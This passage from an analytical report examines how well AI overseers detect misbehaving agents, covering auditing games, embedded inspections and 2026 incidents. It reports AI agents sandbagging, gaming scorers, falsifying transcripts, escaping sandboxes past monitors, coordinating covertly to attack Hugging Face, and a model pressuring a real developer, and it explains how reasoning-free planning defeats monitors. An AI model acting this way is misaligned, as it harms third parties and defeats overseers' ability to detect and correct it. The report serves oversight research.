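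The main objection is that planted problems may not resemble real ones. Red teams usually create them with brief extra training, while a real problem might develop gradually and affect much more of the model. In *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts, averaged across tools, on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in denial. It succeeded in only 22.2 per cent when the models had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had received the stronger training. If the way of planting a behaviour can more than halve the detection rate, the rate for a behaviour that nobody planted could also be very different.

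Real problems might be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and Bloom point out that a real sandbagger might have to reason about when to underperform, and an overseer could catch it by reading that reasoning. Their own models underperformed without reasoning about it. But a real sandbagger might also resist the training that easily restored their models' performance. A good score in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that a team would catch a real problem. A bad score is more informative, since a team that misses simple planted problems probably can't be relied on to find subtler ones.

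The score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that tests using only basic attacks can give false confidence in an AI monitor, a program that flags dangerous behaviour by AI agents. In the institute's practice round, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team mostly succeeded by reading transcripts and trying different prompts, although it missed one sandbagger. Against a red team that was trying to win, the same methods led the blue team to recommend Cedar.

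## Inspections of oversight inside AI companies

Unlike the referee of an auditing game, who knows which models are faulty, an inspector at an AI company is looking for problems that nobody planted or listed. But the inspector sees the models, monitors and working habits that the company relies on. In 2026 companies began to publish measurements of their own oversight, and several let outsiders inspect it.

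### What companies measure themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published its computing shares along with a measurement of how well it can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do on its systems. Wheatley explains that an agent's work has become harder to follow because one agent may now delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents.

Oversight is hard even to count when AI agents delegate work. Suppose an engineer approves an agent's plan, and the agent divides the work among 30 sub-agents that nobody watches. The engineer has overseen every plan but only one of the 31 agents, or about 3 per cent. If an automated monitor then reads the records of all 31 agents, coverage rises to 100 per cent, even if the monitor is poor at detecting problems.

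Coverage therefore needs a detection rate beside it. If harmful actions are equally common in the watched and unwatched parts of the work, then

share of harmful actions caught = coverage × detection rate

If a company monitors 98 per cent of its agents' actions and catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones it monitors, it would catch about 59 per cent of all harmful actions. The result would be worse if the unmonitored 2 per cent included actions by the agents with the widest permissions, or if an agent could tell which actions were unmonitored. A monitor that checks the day's records overnight can detect that an agent deleted a database but can't prevent it. A useful disclosure would separate the actions a monitor can block from those it can only report afterwards.

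According to Wheatley, Anthropic published its methods so that other leading developers could take the same measurements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published a comparable measure of agent oversight by early December 2026, so there is nothing to compare Anthropic's figures with. Anthropic currently does its own assessment, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

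### METR's inspection of four companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally and covers 16 February to 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential details it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models so that it could repeat the exercise on a schedule without waiting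 for a product launch.

The main risk METR considered was a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, and what the deployment would need to survive.

To assess what the agents were capable of, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their agents' work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

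To assess motive, METR relied mainly on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour or to benchmarks that measure how often a model misbehaves. That seems sensible given the doubts about whether planted problems resemble real ones, but the real incidents are a biased sample because they include only those somebody noticed.

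As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses that a determined attacker could exploit. Some of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. METR thought that a current model would find this much harder than the researcher did, because current models have to do their hardest thinking in writing. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This reassurance would no longer hold if future models could plan without writing their reasoning down, or learned to keep their plans out of it.

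METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents couldn't hide a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the four companies had enough oversight capacity to deal with a large rogue deployment if they used it, but a company with no reason for suspicion might not investigate.

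METR expresses this judgement in words such as "plausibly" rather than as an overall detection rate, which would have required knowing how often agents had misbehaved unnoticed. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By December, its findings describe companies as they were nine months earlier.

The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the release of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, the report would have covered only the best four, and readers would have taken them for the whole group. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule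 it out.

METR disclosed other compromises. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The lack of comparisons makes the report much less useful for judging oversight capacity, because a regulator could learn from it that monitoring varied in quality but not which company to worry about.

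### What the inspectors may see and publish

Earlier outside reviews depended on what a company chose to share. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Other evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that testing the finished model isn't enough, for three reasons. First, a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Second, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and nobody can discover that by prompting the model. Third, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being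 tested, can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides whether a given piece of information belongs in one of them.

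A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for their work, including periods during which the company can ask them to delay publication. The terms differ from one group to the next:

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
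| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and interprets the categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
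| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a severe limit because these models can cause trouble before any customer sees them. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and METR's report was about the same kind of system. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version of Transluce's findings. The committee could act on them, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

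Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually open account of the terms of Transluce's access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access during the pilot. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. However, it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers of the final report should at least know what the inspectors couldn't examine.

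*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives engineers a reason to keep quiet, since they know the company will hear about anything Apollo wants to use.

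OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

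The lack of Slack access matters because inspectors must already know a document exists to ask for it, while reading daily messages may reveal problems they didn't expect. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, which in her view help inspectors find their blind spots.

The four groups don't all do the same job, either. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. This may well make the models safer, but it adds to OpenAI's internal oversight, so at most three of the four groups are independent inspectors.

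### Whether the inspectors are independent

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it says several have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. OpenAI does not pay Transluce but covers its computing costs during the pilot.

Critics don't think this is enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. The free tokens METR receives are worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic could also withdraw METR's access at any time.

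Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The bank can't remove its examiners, however, and they work for a government regulator that can order it to change its practices. METR has no such power, so it depends on customers, legislators or the company's own board to act on its findings. Its one advantage over bank examiners is that it can publish its findings, while they must keep most of theirs confidential.

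METR's record counts against the charge that it merely approves what Anthropic does. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that the argument relied on. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An inspector afraid of losing access would probably have avoided both verdicts. However, METR admitted in its report on the four companies that it had decided not to make some criticisms, and outsiders can't know how many.

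Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer much of what Gyges objects to, because the company could no longer end the inspection on its own.

### How far a reader can check a finding

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding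 Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can learn that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, but not what those estimates and details were.

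This leaves an outsider with three kinds of claim. Some rest on published data, so another researcher could repeat the calculation. Others rest on redacted evidence that METR describes in general terms. A reader can judge whether evidence of that kind would support the conclusion, but not whether the actual evidence does. The rest are METR's judgements about evidence that it says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

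Anthropic may have reasons for the secrecy other than hiding bad news. Details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI should be reluctant to see them published. But Anthropic decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it has a strong interest in what people conclude about the company.

Even so, readers know more because of the inspection. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative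 than "less than two". Neither version was false, but the public one was more reassuring, and only someone who had read both could point this out.

Midway through the inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so the 6 per cent share that Anthropic reported for safety research in July remains the company's own figure. Bot Mutiny adds that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

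A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would help more than further explanation from METR. If two groups read the redacted material separately and reached the same conclusion, the public would rely less on either group's judgement. The groups would need to use similar methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Preferably, the two groups would work in separate offices and have separate social circles.

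### The size of evaluators and what they have tested

METR told journalists in 2026 that it had about 35 employees, according to Gyges. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. That is around $2 million per employee, so money is unlikely to be METR's tightest constraint, although the commitments may cover several years.

METR's list of publications, a rough record of its output, includes ten inspections from January to early November 2026: four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two evaluations of models before their release, two tests of companies' monitoring systems, the assessment of Anthropic's research and the report on four companies. METR also investigated a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents. Seven of the ten inspections concern Anthropic alone, two concern OpenAI alone, and one covers both companies along with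 Google and Meta. Anthropic therefore features in eight and Google in one. This difference more likely reflects which companies allow inspections than how much inspection each one needs.

The UK AI Security Institute has roughly twice METR's staff by McAleese's count, yet its blue team misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging game. The result reflects the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the institute. Few organisations have published a comparable test of their own auditors. METR's inspections are useful, but they don't measure how many planted problems its staff would miss.

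In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. An evaluator doesn't need a company's permission to test such models, but having the weights wouldn't show how DeepSeek monitors any AI agents it uses internally.

These organisations also share expertise, so adding up their staff can overstate how many separate inspections they could carry out. METR is working with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If all three assessed the same company, the same few specialists might advise on each assessment.

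### Whether headcount limits inspection

Gyges considers 35 people far too few to check a company with thousands of employees, but the comparison is partly misleading because an inspector can take a sample. If METR reads 300 randomly chosen agent transcripts and finds no serious violation, then by the rule of three the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 1 per cent. The bound is almost the same whether the company produced ten thousand transcripts or ten million. If METR recognises only half of the violations it reads, the bound doubles to 2 per cent.

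Rare events require much larger samples. To show that violations occur in fewer than one transcript in a million, METR would have to read about three million transcripts without finding one. Automated monitors can read that many, and inspectors would then need to test the monitors. Inspectors also need permission to draw the sample themselves, because a company that chose the 300 transcripts could invalidate the calculation.

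Testing monitors takes few people. The exercise at Anthropic in early 2026 took one METR researcher three weeks. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. Both exercises revealed weaknesses that the companies' much larger staffs had missed. The research assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 people for eleven weeks), which is still small relative to the size of the company.

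Covering the whole industry continuously would take more. Keeping a research assessment of that size going at each of the four companies would take ten full-time people, and keeping a resident team of six at each would take 24. That is more than two-thirds of METR's staff, some of whom work on operations, policy or basic research. Even a team of six can't investigate everything. Apollo's six will spend four months on one broad question, whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, which leaves out biological misuse, computer security and much else. Testing a complete agent, including the software around the model, also remains expensive, according to Solaiman.

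A shortage of inspectors also delays results. METR's conclusions about the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. More inspectors could presumably have shortened the delay, although negotiating redactions may have taken some of that time.

Many of the limits described above would remain even with more staff. If METR had sent 25 people to Anthropic instead of two and a half, the company could still have redacted the same evidence and dropped the same check. Ten more researchers at Transluce still couldn't publish anything about an internal-only model. Restrictions on access and publication probably limit what the public learns about the leading companies more than headcount does. Headcount would become the tighter limit if governments gave inspectors a legal right of entry, because demand for inspections would rise much faster than anyone could train inspectors.

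The supply of inspectors can shrink while the field grows. If the METR employee who received an offer from Anthropic had accepted it, the number of AI safety researchers would have stayed the same, but there would have been one fewer independent inspector. Anthropic might have gained a better internal risk team. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which usually stop people from moving between a company and its inspectors for a fixed time. Such rules protect the credibility of an inspection, but they also temporarily keep some of the few qualified people from doing the work.

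## Repeated tests and incidents as models improve

METR's reassurance about the four companies in early 2026 depended on AI models needing to write out their hardest thinking. Companies can't keep that true by hiring more people, and the same staff with the same monitors may catch less if the next model can do more of that thinking without writing it down.

### What oversight relies on

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how oversight might get worse. They drew on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that current oversight relies on properties of today's models that will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them, and described more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, future models might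 store their memories in a form that people can't read.

These are forecasts, and the experts disagreed about some underlying questions, including whether models will stop reasoning in text altogether and whether watching an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm. In the study, "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance of something happening before AI systems take over AI research entirely.

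UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing techniques largely work well on current systems. The lead author, Taylor, added as a personal view that people can usually catch an AI system that deliberately does something bad, but that "we might be playing on easy-mode today". Nobody routinely tracks many of the properties the study examines, so some could be lost without anyone noticing.

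Written reasoning is the most informative of these properties. Suppose an agent tidying a company's storage deletes a folder of test results. The command is the same whether the agent mistook the folder for rubbish or wanted to hide a failed test. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning as well as its commands may find the motive, possibly before the agent deletes anything.

Models write out their reasoning because it helps them. On tasks hard enough to require this, a model can't easily leave the reasoning out, so the text is useful evidence. The ICML paper *Monitoring Monitorability* supports this account, reporting that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that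 this advantage might be fragile.

In March 2026, models were still poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model trying to hide something would therefore have had trouble keeping it out of the text.

### Results from December 2026

UK AISI began tracking these properties in its pre-release tests of new models. By 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the institute's main figures.

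The institute gave models mathematics problems to answer without writing any working, and rated each problem by the time that a student who does well in mathematics competitions would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, while the best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. By this measure, the difficulty of the problems that a model can solve without leaving anything for a monitor to read has grown nearly sevenfold. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that solves 40-minute algebra problems this way can't necessarily plan a deception that would take a person 40 minutes to work out.

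OpenAI's reassuring result from March also applies less well to recent models, which are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to. They still have trouble sustaining this over tens of thousands of words, and the test doesn't measure how often models do it without instructions.

Another experiment tested a monitor directly. Testers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while the monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent of theirs, and an unnamed newer model did so in 32 per cent.

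The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. That makes it the right figure for judging the monitor, which has nothing to detect when the model refuses. Across all runs, the model got out undetected in about 16 per cent (0.36 × 0.45). This is closer to the risk from this model, although the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor did catch nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions.

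The share of attempts that got past the monitor at least tripled between these tests because the models had changed, not because any overseer had left or forgotten anything. Over the same period, by McAleese's counts, the number of technical safety researchers was growing by perhaps 20 to 30 per cent a year. People could use the extra hours to build better monitors, but the hours alone would not restore the old detection rate.

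凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also considers Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found a significant decline in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. These findings are more believable because neither company gains much by admitting them. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

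Other abilities have improved. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. Companies had worked on those safeguards, whereas readable reasoning came as a by-product of how models work, and developers may lose it while trying to improve something else.

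### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from even well-run tests. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. In a related finding from OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no serious misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, and always behaves well when it suspects one, then only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

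That is the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide it isn't, or may behave the same either way. It may also wonder about this just as often during ordinary work, in which case the 960 runs would be fairly representative. We can't tell which of these is true from the 96 per cent figure alone.

Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits for cases where awareness of a test influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the share of such cases was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema's complaint about this omission seems fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct the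 audit's results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following dates come mainly from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*:

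| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the open internet from their sandbox |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but testing continues |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board they use to plan the attack |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
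| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew it had caused the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI discovered its role 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

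OpenAI's staff and tools noticed early signs in May and June, so its oversight capacity was clearly greater than the oversight it achieved. Giving one person the job of following up the June alert and the authority to stop the tests might have helped, while more safety researchers would not necessarily have done so.

McAleese's list counted 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, but nobody could have predicted the events of July from that number. METR's inspection in February and March was a better guide, because METR warned of small rogue deployments that would soon become more robust. That forecast was mostly accurate, but the July events were larger than it suggested.

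OpenAI later invited METR to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they put great effort into defeating a transcript check that OpenAI had never built.

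Three people carried out the inquiry, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing, or more than $20,000 for each person-day on site. They needed the computing because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each transcript were a million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and roughly 36 working years for all of them.

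The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These assistants made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The assistants also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its assistants had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

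Greater access probably improved the inquiry more than a fourth investigator would have. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. It then invited the team back twice, raised the team's text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a wider search. The team substantially revised its report each time. It estimates that the final data covered slightly over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as the team could tell, they did so only in small trials.

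METR could not answer some questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data to see how often similar things had happened before. The team could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down, so it could not test whether the behaviour would recur. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing how well the company's safeguards and response worked. The evidence on what OpenAI noticed and when therefore comes from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing timeline.

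### The institute's own incident

UK AISI had its own incident that July while testing Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the most serious case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

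This incident has a known number of runs, which is unusual. Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 36 per cent. Outsiders can't calculate such a rate for most incidents at companies, because they don't know how many similar runs ended without trouble.

The institute had the largest technical staff on McAleese's list, including specialists in monitoring, so by headcount it should have been among the safest places in the world to run such a test. But internet access was standard in its hacking tests, and one of the changes it promised afterwards was to monitor tests in real time. This suggests that staff had not been in a position to stop the model while it acted. In a July account of cheating in its tests, UK AISI also described a milder case, in which a model with an impossible task tried to get into the institute's test systems from outside and set off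 a security alert.

The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then restricted internet access, added the real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. Most testing could resume around 1 October, eight weeks after the institute published its report on the incident. The institute ran none of its most dangerous tests during those weeks, but a count of its staff would have shown no change because it still employed people who knew how to run them.

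Unlike METR's team, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) could still run the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and tried it again. Mythos 5 often concluded, for reasons that didn't hold up, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

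A model that suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave well to pass, or may behave badly by treating real people as if they didn't exist. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but the two expert teams that studied this behaviour, at the institute and Anthropic, disagree about the reason. According to XenoSpectrum, the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated. The disagreement matters because only better training would give reason to expect the same behaviour outside a test.

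### What incidents leave out

Incidents are the most realistic evidence of what overseers miss, since nobody staged them. But *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that agents in the recent cases left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made the cases much easier to notice. An agent that left little evidence would be missing from the record, so the known cases probably make AI agents look worse at hiding misbehavior than they are.

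The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published

Suppose companies publish every incident they detect. If 40 incidents happen in one year and companies detect a quarter of them, the public hears of 10. If 30 happen the next year and better monitors detect 60 per cent, the public hears of 18. Reports have risen by 80 per cent although incidents have fallen by a quarter. In practice, a company that publishes no incidents may have excellent models, broken monitors or lawyers who advise silence. UK AISI sensibly presents its figures on cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

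The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake would partly work here. Suppose one monitor finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second monitor found half of the first one's incidents, so its detection rate is roughly 50 per cent and the true total is about 30. Together the monitors found 25, so both missed about 5. However, the calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently. Two monitors that both rely on written reasoning would miss the same incidents, and the estimate would be too low. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together, and the results could help in choosing monitors for this calculation.

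Time to detection is more informative than a count of incidents because it reflects how well the overseers perform. In another case that OpenAI published and Rein cites, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. This is far better than the weeks that passed before July's discovery, but most of the delay came after a human had started to look, so a faster monitor would have saved only a few minutes.

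### How long a test result lasts

OpenAI's finding that models struggle to control their reasoning needed serious qualification within nine months. Four months after METR's inspection, 700 agents took part in an attack on another company. Results can also become outdated because newer models behave more safely. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards and that its successor never did. The 48 per cent figure would therefore be badly misleading as a guide to OpenAI's newest model, though the zero comes from the company's own test and the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

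Headcounts go out of date much more slowly than test results. McAleese's technical total from September 2025 is probably about a quarter too low by now just because the field has grown. That error is small enough for a count to stay useful for a year or two without being updated.

A company's detection rate goes out of date when the company starts using a more capable model, which may happen before the public hears of the model. Testing every model that OpenAI had released by July would have missed the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Redwood Research has proposed reports on how easy new models are to monitor, covering all general-purpose internal models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. Six months also seems a reasonable limit for trusting a detection rate at a leading company, with an earlier test whenever a major new model goes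 into internal use. There is little evidence for exactly six months, but a yearly test would have been too slow for 2026.

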